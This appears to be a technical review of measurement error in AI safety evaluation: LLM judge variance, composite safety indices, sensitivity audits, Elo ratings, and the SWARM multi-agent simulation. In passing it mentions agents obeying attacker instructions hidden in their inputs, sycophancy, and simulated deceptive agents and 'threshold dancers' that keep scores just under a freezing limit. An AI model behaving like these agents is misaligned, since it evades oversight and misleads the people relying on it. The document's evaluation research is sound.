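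A simple technical fault can also spoil a crossed study. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, the service that passed requests to the judges was storing their replies. At first, 99.8 per cent of repeated calls returned an exact copy of an earlier answer, which would have made the judges appear to have no noise.

### Total evaluation error

Solomon Messing applies generalizability theory to whole evaluation pipelines in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, and calls the result total evaluation error. The paper's safety study uses 36 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Four models responded to each prompt, and Messing dropped three refusals, leaving 141 items. Three judges rated each response as safe or unsafe, using five versions of the judging prompt and eight repetitions. About 94 per cent of the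 responses were safe, and the variance was concentrated in the rest, where the judges disagreed about whether a refusal was adequate.

The middle column below gives the published shares of the error variance in the average safety rating, for a design that averages over three judges and five prompts. The last column gives the shares for the more common design with one judge and one prompt, calculated from the published ones with the formula above, ignoring the smaller components.

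| Source | Three judges, five prompts | One judge, one prompt (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% | 34% |
| Items | 20.8% | 5% |
| Item-by-judge | 16.7% | 13% |
| Prompt-by-judge | 12.4% | 48% |

Effects involving the judge accounted for about 73 per cent of the error variance in the full design and about 95 per cent in the simple one. The prompt's own effect accounted for less than half a per cent. Rewording the prompt barely changed the average score across judges, but it shifted individual judges' scores in different directions, which matters a great deal to an evaluator who uses only one judge.

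According to Messing, using three judges and three prompts cuts the standard error by 49 per cent, at nine times the cost. The calculated column gives the same figure, which suggests the conversion is about right. By the same calculation, an evaluator who can only triple the budget would cut the error by about 39 per cent with three judges, 17 per cent with three prompts or 6 per cent with three times as many items. The full design costs 120 times as much as the simple one and reduces the error by only a further 5 per cent.

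Conventional standard errors count only the variation between test items. In the safety study and another that labelled political content, they were 53 to 70 per cent smaller than the corrected standard errors, so the confidence intervals should have been two to three times as wide.

These results come from three judges that Messing chose. They do not describe AILuminate's published scores, because AILuminate's first version used an ensemble of judges and later versions use a purpose-built evaluator. The judge-related share stayed between 68 and 83 per cent when any one judge was left out, so no single outlier explains its size. But three judges give only a rough idea of how much judges in general differ.

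### Why more items can make an interval worse

When a study uses one judge and one prompt, every item shares the error from that choice, so a conventional confidence interval narrows around the wrong value as the sample grows. Messing measured this effect with 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, using the average over three judges and five prompts as the target. Conventional 95 per cent intervals from a single judge and prompt contained the target about as often as they should with 100 comparisons, but only 78 per cent of the time with 2,000. If the error from the choice of judge and prompt is roughly bell-shaped, 78 per cent coverage at 2,000 comparisons implies about 94 per cent at 100 and 49 per cent at 10,000. The estimate still becomes slightly more accurate as the sample grows.

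Developers can exploit the error that remains. When one judge with one prompt replaces the human voters, a developer who submits 27 versions of a model and publishes only the best result would gain an expected 56 Arena rating points from noise alone. Averaging over three judges and five prompts reduces the gain to 32 points. With 3,464 comparisons per model, the gain would be 41 points for the single judge and 7 for the panel, because the larger sample removes most of the other noise but not the single judge's error.

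### Single scores and averages

Other studies appear to disagree about how much the judge matters. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered the MT-Bench questions and then judged all the answers, including their own. When one judge scored one answer to each of the 80 questions, differences between the judges' average scores accounted for over 94 per cent of the variance in a model's benchmark score.

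Individual scores depend much less on the judge than averages do. With Llama 3.3 70B under test, the variance was 0.88 between questions, 0.24 between repeated answers and 0.50 between judges, with another 1.13 unexplained. The judge therefore accounted for 18 per cent of the variance in a single score. Averaging over 80 questions divides every component except the judge's by 80, which raises the judge's share to 95 per cent. This is close to the calculated share for AILuminate with one judge and one prompt, although the match is partly luck, since Zhu and colleagues did not vary the prompt.

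*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for German public administration, compared repeated scores of individual outputs from one judge with scores of the same outputs from three judges made by different companies. The standard deviation was 0.043 to 0.054 within the judge and 0.100 to 0.221 between judges, depending on the measure. The paper describes this as two to four times the variance, but the figures are standard deviations, so the variance between judges was roughly 5 to 17 times as large. Rerunning one judge therefore reveals very little of the uncertainty. The judges differed in more than leniency, because they also ranked the outputs differently. For example, one judge counted an answer as faithful to its source only if the source stated the causal link explicitly, while another accepted a reasonable inference.

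Disagreements about individual items can have little effect on the total. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) replayed 378 moves from a simulated crisis exercise, in which an adjudicator sets the difficulty of each move and a die decides whether it succeeds, using the same die rolls each time. Replacing the written rules with a panel of four language models changed the outcome of 40 moves, but successes rose only from 271 to 279, because 24 moves changed from failure to success and 16 from success to failure. An evaluator reporting a pass rate could ignore this disagreement, but it matters when the judge is used to decide which interactions to accept, because the two adjudicators would accept different ones.

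Messing also analysed MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. A program marks the answers against a key, so no judge contributes to the error. Differences between questions accounted for 80 per cent of the error variance in average accuracy, and prompts for 2.7 per cent. Adding questions is therefore the best way to reduce the error until no more are available, after which adding prompts helps.

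The low figure for prompts depends on a decision, made before the analysis, about which prompts to include. Messing reasonably excluded a fifth version that didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, because many responses to it were cut off before giving an answer. Including it and marking those responses wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7 to 70 per cent.

### Levels and differences

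In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict the AILuminate result. In their tool, SimpleAudit, an auditor model questions the model under test and a judge scores the conversation. When they varied all three roles on eight Norwegian safety scenarios, the tested model had the largest effect on the scores. They measured each effect with partial η², which is the variation due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. It was 0.52 for the tested model, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. These values are not shares of a total, so they need not add up to 1.

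Messing asked how uncertain an average safety rating is and did not treat the tested model as a separate factor, whereas Gautam and colleagues asked whether the scores distinguish one model from another, so they were looking for differences between the tested models. They also made those differences larger by including versions of the models with the ability to refuse removed. Among the ordinary safe models alone, the figures were 0.86 for the tested model, 0.73 for the auditor and 0.69 for the judge, so the tested model still had the highest figure, but by a smaller margin.

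As noted earlier, a judge's general leniency cancels when an evaluator compares two models, but its preferences among models do not. If the leniency has variance σ²(judge) and the model-specific error has variance σ²(model × judge), the variance due to the choice of judge is:

for one model's score: σ²(judge) + σ²(model × judge)

for the difference between two models: 2 × σ²(model × judge)

The difference between two models' scores includes the model-specific error from both, so a comparison is more dependable than a single score only if judges differ more in general leniency than in how they treat particular models.

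The MT-Bench scores that Zhu and colleagues published include an example of each case. The table shows the scores the five judges gave Gemini 3 Flash and the lead they gave it over two other models.

| Judge | Gemini's score (out of 10) | Lead over GPT-5.2 | Lead over Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 8.02 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Llama | 8.98 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| GPT | 8.20 | −0.47 | 2.11 |
| Gemini | 9.88 | 0.17 | 2.72 |
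| Claude | 8.68 | 0.19 | 2.69 |
| Standard deviation | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.12 |

Subtracting the score of GPT-5.2, another strong model, from Gemini's cancels most of the disagreement between judges. The remaining disagreement of 0.25 is much larger than the average lead of 0.03, and GPT is the only judge that puts itself ahead. The judges disagree more about the gap between Gemini and the weaker Qwen model than about Gemini's own score, because the Qwen and Llama judges give almost everything a high mark. Subtraction removes differences in leniency but not in how much of the scale each judge uses.

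Gautam and colleagues argue that the judge in SimpleAudit mostly raises or lowers all scores by a similar amount, so most of its effect cancels in comparisons. Their evidence is that the better local judges usually came within one step of a stronger reference judge on a five-step severity scale, and seldom disagreed with it about which cases were critical. They did not measure how much of the effect cancels. The claim does not extend to the smallest judge, which rated 44 per cent of the severe failures as minor or acceptable.

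Unlike the judge, which only changes how the result is scored, the auditor changes what the tested model does, so its effect does not cancel. A frontier model acting as the auditor pushed all the safe models towards low scores, which sharply narrowed the gaps between them. A stronger auditor can therefore be worse for ranking models, even though it is better for finding failures.

Bias does not cancel this way in a welfare figure, because expected harm depends on the level of the score. Even in a comparison, it cancels only partly once the scores pass through a nonlinear function. In the earlier SWARM example, adding 0.1 to composite scores of 0 and 0.8 reduces the gap between their expected surpluses from 1.00 to 0.92.

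### What a panel of judges can fix

Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges on a panel, so that each question goes to only one of them. With five judges and 80 questions, each judge scores 16, and the total number of calls is the same as for a single judge. The usual method, in which every judge scores every answer, would take five times as many. Rotation gives each judge's average leniency equal weight in the result.

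They tested this with five calls per question and measured how often each method's winner differed from the full panel's. The winner differed in 51 per cent of trials with a single judge and 33 per cent with randomly chosen judges. The rate fell to 27 per cent when all five judges scored one answer, and to 20 per cent when the judges rotated over five different answers. Rotation did better because it also averaged out the randomness in the tested model's answers. On MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, the single judge's winner differed in 20 per cent of trials, while every panel method matched the full panel each time. Having a panel therefore sometimes matters more than how evaluators use it.

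The judge's instructions may matter more than the number of judges. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, reaching a reliability of 0.8 with 30 MT-Bench questions took 18 judges with a generic scoring guide, but three with the benchmark's own instructions, which include a wider scale and reference answers for some subjects.

Averaging works badly when a judge fails. Suppose three judges should each give 0.8, but the program cannot read one judge's output and records it as zero. The average falls to 0.53, while the median stays at 0.8. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) found that such failures affected 0.6 per cent of scores on one dataset and 3.4 per cent on another, where the smallest judge's rate was 33 per cent. In the example above, a judge that failed a third of the time would lower the average score by about 0.09.

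Acharya and colleagues prove that one failed judge can bias the average without limit, however large the panel. But they allow the failed judge's score to become more extreme as the panel grows. If scores must lie between 0 and 1, one failed judge among N can move the average by at most 1/N, so a larger panel reduces the effect of a single failure. A larger panel doesn't help if the same fraction of its members fail.

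The proposed remedy is the geometric median. Each judge rates several qualities at once, so its scores can be treated as a point, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance from all the judges' points. It tolerates failures by fewer than half of the judges, but it is less accurate than the average when the judges' errors are ordinary noise. Its largest advantages came in tests with deliberately inserted scores far outside the permitted scale, which a simple range check would catch. It is more useful against a judge that gives nearly everything full marks, because a range check would accept those scores.

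Taking the median of a panel also makes outcomes less sensitive to the choice of judges. In Epstein's exercise, removing one of the four judges and taking the median again changed 3.8 per cent of outcomes, compared with 7.9 per cent when one model replaced another as sole judge under stricter instructions. However, the first figure was calculated from the same rulings, so it omits the noise that a fresh run would add.

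A median is no better than an average against a bias that all the judges share. In simulated data, Kishore made the judges, but not the human raters, favour longer texts. The combined score still correlated at 0.88 with the human average, well above the usual standard of 0.70. Reliability was also high, and the bias made it look higher, because the judges agreed about which texts were long. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between the judges' and the humans' scores with the length of each text.

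Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove that agreement alone cannot reveal this kind of problem. If quality and length both vary between answers and both affect the judges' scores, swapping their roles can produce the same pattern of scores, so even unlimited scores would not show which one the judges are responding to.

Shin and Sala rewrite some of the answers to alter a surface feature, such as length or formatting, while trying to keep the quality the same. Any consistent change in the scores then reveals a bias, and their method gives less weight to the judges and patterns of scoring that the rewrites affect. On six datasets with numerical scores, it reduced the average error by 27 per cent on one and by 2 to 5 per cent on the others, compared with the best existing method for each. The method can correct only for features that someone thought to vary, and a rewrite that accidentally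 changes the quality would make a good judge look biased. Shin and Sala also used a validation set to choose the rewrites and tune the method, so an evaluator who copies them will probably still need some human labels.

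## Audits of published composite scores

Much of what is known about testing composite scores comes from country rankings. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment*, applied sensitivity analysis to the Technology Achievement Index, which the United Nations published in 2001. The index is an equally weighted average of eight indicators, including patents, electricity consumption and schooling. Like a safety composite, it measures something that nobody can observe directly, and its builders had to make choices that they could not settle with data.

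### Building one index in many ways

Nardo, Saisana and colleagues (2005), in *Tools for Composite Indicators Building*, ran a broad test of the same index. On each run, a program randomly chose how to put the indicators on a common scale, which indicator to omit (if any), how to combine them, how to set the weights, and which of 20 experts to take weights from. The options for combining indicators were a weighted sum, a geometric mean, and a "multi-criteria" method that compares countries in pairs and adds up the weights of the indicators on which each is ahead. On average, the top 23 countries moved almost three places from their official ranks.

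The researchers then fixed the combining rule as a weighted sum, which the official index uses, and repeated the test on 72 countries. This time they also varied how they filled in missing data. The table shows how much each choice contributed to the variance in the average shift in rank.

| Choice | First-order, any rule | Total effect, any rule | First-order, sum only | Total effect, sum only |
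|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining rule | 24.5% | 42.5% | – | – |
| Indicator left out | 14.8% | 43.5% | 13.5% | 21.4% |
| Expert | 6.8% | 40.2% | 20.2% | 59.2% |
| Weighting method | 3.8% | 32.7% | 21.2% | 62.3% |
| Common scale | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Missing data | – | – | 0.1% | 0.5% |

In the first test, the choices acting alone explained only half the variance. The choice of expert had a small first-order index but a total effect of 40 per cent, mostly through interactions with other choices. Some of that interaction is built into the design, because one of the three weighting methods doesn't use the experts. It gives each country the weights that favour it most, so the choice of expert has no effect in runs that use that method.

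The ranking was much more stable once the combining rule was fixed. With equal weights, for example, South Korea ranked fifth by the sum, ninth by the multi-criteria method and 16th by the geometric mean. It had far more patents than Finland or the United States but very low figures for royalties and the internet. The patents make up for these weaknesses in a sum but largely not in a geometric mean.

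Nardo and colleagues conclude that if the people building an index disagree about how to combine its components, "there is not much hope that a robust index will emerge". In a safety composite, that disagreement is partly about values, such as whether a good score for truthfulness should make up for a bad score for helping with weapons.

### Stated weights and actual influence

In a weighted sum, the weights set how large a gain on one measure makes up for a loss on another. A measure can influence a ranking only if the candidates differ on it, so its weight alone doesn't show how much it matters to the result, although readers usually assume it does.

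Suppose a composite averages two harm rates with equal weights. The true rates are independent, and each has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across models. A program measures the first rate exactly, and a judge with a discrimination (J) of 0.5 measures the second. The judge halves the differences between models, so the second rate has a measured standard deviation of only 5 points. The measured variances are then 100 and 25, so the first rate accounts for 80 per cent of the composite's variance and the second for 20 per cent. If both were measured exactly, each would account for 50 per cent. Rescaling both measures to the same range would restore the balance, but it would also double the judge's random errors.

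Correlations between the components have a similar effect. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights and equal variances. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 and neither correlates with publications, teaching and administration each explain 66 per cent of the variance in the overall rating, and publications explain 23 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because the correlated measures overlap. Similarly, a safety composite with three similar jailbreak benchmarks and one privacy benchmark would favour jailbreak resistance by more than the three-to-one ratio of the weights.

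Paruolo and colleagues checked six published indices, including the UN's Human Development Index and two university league tables. In many cases, an indicator's stated importance was very different from its actual influence. Often no set of non-negative weights could have fixed this, because of the correlations between indicators. *Weights as Importance in Composite Indicators*, by Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo, reports important discrepancies in most composite indicators.

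A measure's importance can differ from its influence on a ranking without anything being wrong. If every model is equally truthful, truthfulness should not affect their ranking, however important it is. The difference is a concern when a measure has little influence because the judge cannot detect real differences between models, or a lot of influence because several benchmarks measure the same thing.

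### An impossible result in the Token Efficiency Index

*The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) applies these methods to AI spending. AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text, and the index scores organisations from 0 to 100 on how economically they use tokens. It combines the share of input that an organisation reads from a cache of stored text, its ratio of cache reads to writes, and its use of expensive models. Each organisation receives the weights that favour it most in comparisons with random groups of 15 peers.

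The ratio of cache reads to writes had a first-order index of 0.69 and a total-effect index of 0.48. With independent inputs, the total-effect index cannot be lower than the first-order index, because it adds the effects of interactions to the first-order effect.

Wong and colleagues attribute the result to a correlation of −0.30 between this ratio and the share of input read from the cache. But they also say they sample each metric separately from its own distribution, which makes the sampled values independent even if the original data are correlated. A negative correlation would also tend to have the opposite effect. In a sum of two equally important metrics with a correlation of −0.30, each would have a first-order index of 0.35 and a total effect of 0.65.

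Estimation error is a more likely explanation. At least one of the two figures must be wrong by more than 0.1. The other metrics' total effects are 0.41 and 0.26, so an error of that size could change which metric ranks first. Wong and colleagues advise readers to treat the indices as approximate. But when an estimate breaks a mathematical rule, the analyst should increase the sample or look for a bug before interpreting any of the results.

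Even accurate indices would show only which metrics explain the differences between organisations' scores, not whether the weighting method is sound. A simpler check in the same paper, which compares rankings under different weights, is more informative about the method. The ranking under equal weights had a correlation of only 0.14 with the ranking under the standard version of the flexible weights, and 0.54 with the ranking under the version the index uses. One organisation ranked eighth under both equal weights and the version the index uses, but 32nd under the standard version. The paper also reports that scores barely change under other reasonable ways of building the index. But 36 of the 39 organisations score above 90, so ranks can change a lot even when scores barely do.

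### The reliability of a composite safety score

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work, for example by splitting a task among several copies of it. Across 60,112 scored responses, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1 per cent of the variance in whether a response counted as safe, while the choice of scaffold explained 0.5 per cent.

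These figures understate the importance of scaffolds. Part of the benchmarks' share comes from some being harder than others. Only 34 per cent of direct answers passed the sycophancy test, for instance. A hard benchmark lowers every model's score but need not affect their ranking. The scaffolds' share is small partly because their effects cancel out. The map-reduce scaffold lowered safety scores by about 19 percentage points on the truthfulness benchmark but raised them by about 7 on unnecessary refusals. On sycophancy, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 17 points and raised Llama 4's by 19.

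A composite is useful for ranking models if the same models tend to do well on every benchmark. In this study, general differences between models explained 1.5 per cent of the variance, and differences that depended on the benchmark explained 1.9 per cent. Gringras used generalizability theory to estimate the composite's reliability, G, from variance components like these. The estimate is 0.251, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

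*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an early 2026 account of the study, gave different figures. Benchmarks explained 19.3 per cent of the variance and scaffolds 0.4 per cent, and G was 0.000, with an interval up to 0.752. That interval includes reliabilities high enough for many purposes, so it did not support the post's conclusion that no composite of these benchmarks had a reliability above zero. The later paper shows that the estimate changes easily. G is still 0.00 if Gringras restores the data that the final analysis excludes, but it rises to 0.58 if the composite leaves out sycophancy.

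An interval from 0.000 to 0.879 could mean that the ranking depends entirely on which benchmarks the evaluator chose, or that it is fairly dependable. The interval is this wide mainly because the calculation covers only five models, so more responses from the same five would hardly narrow it. Gringras argues that a developer should not base a release decision on such a composite, which is sensible when the evidence for its reliability is this weak. However, the wide interval does not show that composites are unreliable. Gringras projects that G would rise to 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds.

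Scoring errors were large enough to distort some of the comparisons, and they would not cancel out because they affected some systems more than others. In a side experiment, the program that extracted answer letters mistook the pronoun "I" for an answer. The gap between two agent frameworks was 48 points with this bug and fell to 15 once Gringras fixed it. In the main study, the scoring program reads the last answer in each response instead of the first. This raised Llama 4's score on the bias benchmark from 76.7 to 93.0 per cent, because Llama 4 tends to reason at length before it answers, but made little difference to the other models.

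The study's check of many alternative analytic choices did not reveal the bug. Gringras found it by reading the raw outputs.

### What goes into the composite

A composite also inherits the faults of the benchmarks in it. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its headline metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. A model that labelled every record unsafe would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though it could not tell safe records from unsafe ones.

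Whether R-Judge measures safety or general ability depends on the metric. Scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, correlated at 0.71 with the average of R-Judge's true positive and true negative rates, but at only 0.16 with the true negative rate alone. Another benchmark, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score and the worst true negative rate on R-Judge.

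AgentHarm seems to measure more than incompetence. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for academic knowledge, its scores correlated at 0.72 with scores on a separate jailbreak test, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation provides little evidence about other kinds of safety.

The published scores are enough to build a simple composite and test it. The third benchmark, InjecAgent, measures how well an agent resists instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material it reads. If an evaluator averaged the three benchmarks with equal weights, using the mean of R-Judge's two rates as its score, InjecAgent would explain 58 per cent of the variance in the composite, R-Judge 33 per cent and AgentHarm 20 per cent. Models differ most on InjecAgent, and its scores tend to rise with those on R-Judge.

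The same composite would give two very different models almost equal scores:

| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.577 | **0.529** |
| Mistral Large | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.24 | **0.587** | 0.517 |

Llama completes few harmful tasks but often obeys hidden instructions, while Mistral Large completes many harmful tasks but seldom obeys hidden instructions. Mistral scores slightly higher on the average, and Llama scores slightly higher on the geometric mean. Llama is the better choice for a buyer who worries mainly about malicious users, and Mistral for one who worries mainly about attackers, but neither composite shows this difference.

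Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples. With seven models, the true negative rate on R-Judge correlated at −0.64 with AgentHarm scores, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models.

### What Elo ratings hide

Some leaderboards convert a judge's verdicts into Elo ratings, which give each model a single number. A logistic curve turns the difference between two models' ratings into the probability that one beats the other. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) examined the conversion to Elo ratings in Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions on which a judge compares each model's answers with a baseline model's.

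Four judges scored the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and also gave an overall verdict. If the judges followed their instructions, the five scores should largely explain the verdicts. On average, the scores left about 55 per cent of the variance in the verdicts unexplained, ranging from 26 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to about 90 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. After conversion to Elo ratings, the scores explained almost 100 per cent of the variance.

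Feuer and colleagues argue that converting pairwise verdicts into ratings hides the uncertainty by forcing the verdicts into a consistent order. For example, if model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 70 per cent of an equal number of comparisons, all three get the same rating. The equal ratings hide this cycle and wrongly imply that every match is even.

Averaging over hundreds of verdicts probably explains part of the improvement too. The five criteria were also hard to tell apart, with most correlations between them above 0.93. If a judge preferred one model's style, it would give that model higher scores on every criterion and a higher rating, and the criteria would still appear to explain the rating perfectly. A stable Elo ranking is therefore weak evidence that the judge applied the stated criteria. Not all unexplained variance is error, since a good judge might reasonably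 give safety more weight on some questions than on others.

### The case for a single number

Nardo and colleagues say that composites summarise complicated subjects, are easier to follow than a long list of indicators, and help the public hold institutions to account. The economist Amartya Sen at first opposed them but changed his mind because the Human Development Index put his own ideas about human capabilities into practice. Nardo and colleagues also warn that a composite can hide a serious failing in one area, and that its builders can choose the weights to get the result they want.

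Even without a published composite, a company that has to pick one model will weigh the separate scores against one another, probably in a meeting and without writing the weights down. A published formula at least lets critics change the weights and see how the result changes. Combining measures also reduces the effect of independent errors, which is why the projected reliability in Gringras's study rises as benchmarks are added. Gringras still prefers a table with a row for each kind of safety and a column for each way of deploying the model, so that readers can find the score for their own case.

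A composite can also be useful without ranking anything. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a weighted basket of metrics for checking a language model's work in settings such as hospitals, with a person reviewing any case on which the evaluators disagree. Errors in the weights matter less here because the composite is used only to decide who looks at the case next.

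An example from Clegg and colleagues shows the limits of this approach. Patients who have ever had bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug, can suffer fatal lung damage if they receive high levels of oxygen during an operation. A summary of a patient's records that left out the drug could be accurate in every other respect and score well on most metrics. If all the judges missed the omission, they would agree with each other, and nobody would review the case. Clegg and colleagues acknowledge that detecting omissions is an unsolved problem.

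None of these audits covers MLCommons' safety grades or the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, so they don't show whether either publisher tests its weights or graders. Anyone relying on such an index should look for results showing how the scores change when the weights are changed, the graders are replaced, or each indicator is left out in turn. These tests matter most near a grade boundary. If the pass mark is 80 and a system scores 81, with normally distributed error and a standard deviation of 2 points, there is a 31 per cent chance that its true score is below the pass mark.

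## Simulated agent populations and games

An audit of a composite score does not cover payoffs or welfare. Researchers usually study these with a simulation or a game, because they can seldom observe who gained and who lost from an AI system's behaviour. They have to choose the payoffs themselves, so their results are most useful for showing how much those choices matter.

SWARM, the source of the data-cleaning example, covers more of these stages than any other published simulation discussed here. Aiersilan and Savitt ran seven scenarios, each with five to ten agents of fixed types. Honest agents try to do the job, opportunists cut corners, deceptive agents inflate their signals, and adversaries try to do damage. They ran each scenario five times with different random seeds, and each run lasted 20 epochs of 15 steps. The program can also tax transactions, audit at random, let reputations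 decay, and freeze any agent whose average toxicity passes a limit, a rule called a circuit breaker.

### Who pays for the harm

One experiment varied ρ, the share of expected harm that each agent has to bear.

| ρ for each agent | Times the total counts the harm | Toxicity | Welfare (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.315 | 262 (13) |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.315 | 163 (9) |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.315 | 97 (8) |
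| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.315 | 31 (9) |
| 1 | 2 | 0.315 | −68 (12) |

Apart from rounding, the welfare figures lie exactly on a straight line:

welfare = 262.14 − 329.65ρ

The fit is perfect because the agents do not react to ρ. The same interactions take place at every setting, and only the penalty changes. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that their agents treat governance as "mere accounting penalties". In a companion simulation, where agents could change which interactions they accepted, toxicity fell by 34 per cent, so the constant 0.315 is little evidence of how real agents would respond to penalties for harm.

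The formulas count the harm in full against both the initiator and the counterparty, and the program appears to do the same, judging by the published numbers. At a toxicity of 0.315, the average interaction has an expected surplus of 1.06 and an expected harm of 0.63. Counting that harm twice should give a total of about 1.2 times the surplus, while splitting it between the agents should give 0.6 times. The ratio in the table is 330/262, or 1.26.

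Aiersilan and Savitt conclude from the negative welfare at ρ = 1 that making agents bear all the harm is unsustainable, but that figure counts the harm twice. Counting it once gives a welfare of 97, and welfare reaches zero only when the harm is counted about 1.6 times. Charging both agents in full can still be a sensible incentive if either could have prevented the damage. But someone then receives the extra payment, and a measure of social welfare should include the recipient. If the measure included the outsiders, with the harm as their loss and the agents' payments as their income, welfare would be 97 at every value of ρ.

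Random variation between runs affects welfare much less than ρ does. Changing ρ by 0.04 moves welfare by as much as the largest standard deviation between seeds. If ρ were equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, it would account for about 99 per cent of the variance in welfare and the seeds for about 1 per cent.

How harm is counted can also change which population looks best. The highest welfare in the paper, 355, comes from a scenario with "threshold dancers", agents that keep their scores just inside the limit for freezing. The baseline scenario has the same payoffs and scores 181. Neither total appears to include the harm, which is about 75 per cent of the surplus for the threshold dancers and 55 per cent for the baseline. Subtracting it once, and ignoring taxes and reputation, leaves roughly 89 and 82. The threshold dancers' scenario has eight agents and the baseline has five,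 so the baseline has the higher welfare per agent once harm is subtracted.

### The cost of strict governance

According to the paper's abstract, strict governance cuts welfare by over 40 per cent without making the system safer. This figure comes from comparing the baseline scenario, where welfare is 181, with the strict scenario, where it is 109. Toxicity is 0.300 in both. But the strict scenario also has two more agents, an adversary and a second opportunist, and different payoffs (s⁺ = 2.5, s⁻ = 1.5 and h = 3). Equal toxicity could mean that the rules had no effect on it, or that they made up for a worse set of agents.

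Aiersilan and Savitt also changed one rule at a time within the strict scenario, which is a fairer test.

| Change to the strict scenario | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 109 |
| No transaction tax | 0.294 | 136 |
| Circuit breaker loosened from 0.35 to 0.80 | 0.327 | 147 |
| No audits | 0.299 | 112 |
| No decay of reputations | 0.292 | 118 |

The circuit breaker makes the system safer, lowering toxicity by 0.027 (about four standard errors), but it reduces welfare by 26 per cent. The tax reduces welfare by 20 per cent and brings no safety benefit, though part of that loss is an accounting effect, because the agents pay the tax and nobody receives it. Adding up the welfare gains from the four one-at-a-time changes would put the ungoverned total at 187 and the welfare loss from governance at 42 per cent. That is close to the headline figure, but such sums are unreliable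 when the rules interact. A run of the strict scenario with every rule switched off would measure the combined loss directly, but the paper does not report one.

Tightening the circuit breaker's limit to 0.20 made both measures worse, raising toxicity to 0.335 and lowering welfare to 38. This is probably because honest agents have a mean p of 0.742, and so a mean toxicity of 0.258, which is over the limit. A harsh judge could cause the same problem with the limit at 0.35. If it lowered every composite score v by 0.22, the average honest agent's toxicity would rise to 0.35.

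An error of this kind changes which agents take part in later interactions, and multiplying the gains of successive stages would miss that effect. The software page for SWARM describes a similar tipping point, with the population collapsing once adversaries make up somewhere between 37.5 and 50 per cent of it. In a group of eight, those percentages correspond to three and four adversaries, so misjudging a single agent could reverse the forecast.

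### Changing the weights

When Aiersilan and Savitt tested other weights in the composite score, the ranking of agents stayed the same. But the change in honest agents' mean p would raise their surplus by about half, and their net value after harm would more than triple, from 0.41 to 1.33.

The paper concludes that the trade-offs between governance and welfare are robust to the weights, but the published test reports only the mean p of two types of agent. The circuit breaker's limit is a fixed value of 1 − p, so its effect depends on the weights. With equal weights, honest agents have a mean toxicity of 0.319, just under the strict scenario's limit of 0.35. With most of the weight on task progress, their mean toxicity is 0.135, well below the limit.

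Two of the adversarial agents' means are too low for the stated formula, as noted earlier, and the curve would need a steepness of at least 3.3 to produce the lower one. The honest agents' highest mean, 0.865, is too high for the formula. Their task progress averages 0.8, so their mean p could not exceed about 0.843 even if every other signal were perfect. That ceiling would limit the increase in surplus to 47 per cent, compared with the 53 per cent implied by the published means.

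### When a payoff error changes the best choice

SWARM's agents behave the same way whatever the payoffs, so an error in a payoff directly becomes an error in welfare. In a game, the payoffs also determine which choice is best, and an error changes that only if it is large enough to make another choice better. Suppose two companies each decide whether to delay a risky product or release it now. Company A's payoff is listed first.

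| | B delays | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A releases | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The companies' total payoff is highest, at 6, if both delay, and it is 5 if only one releases. If an evaluator understates each company's payoff from mutual delay by 0.4, the total for mutual delay falls to 5.2, which is still the highest. If the error is 0.6, that total falls to 4.8, and the evaluator ranks release by one company highest. An AI adviser that always recommends delay would score 100 per cent with the smaller error and zero with the larger one.

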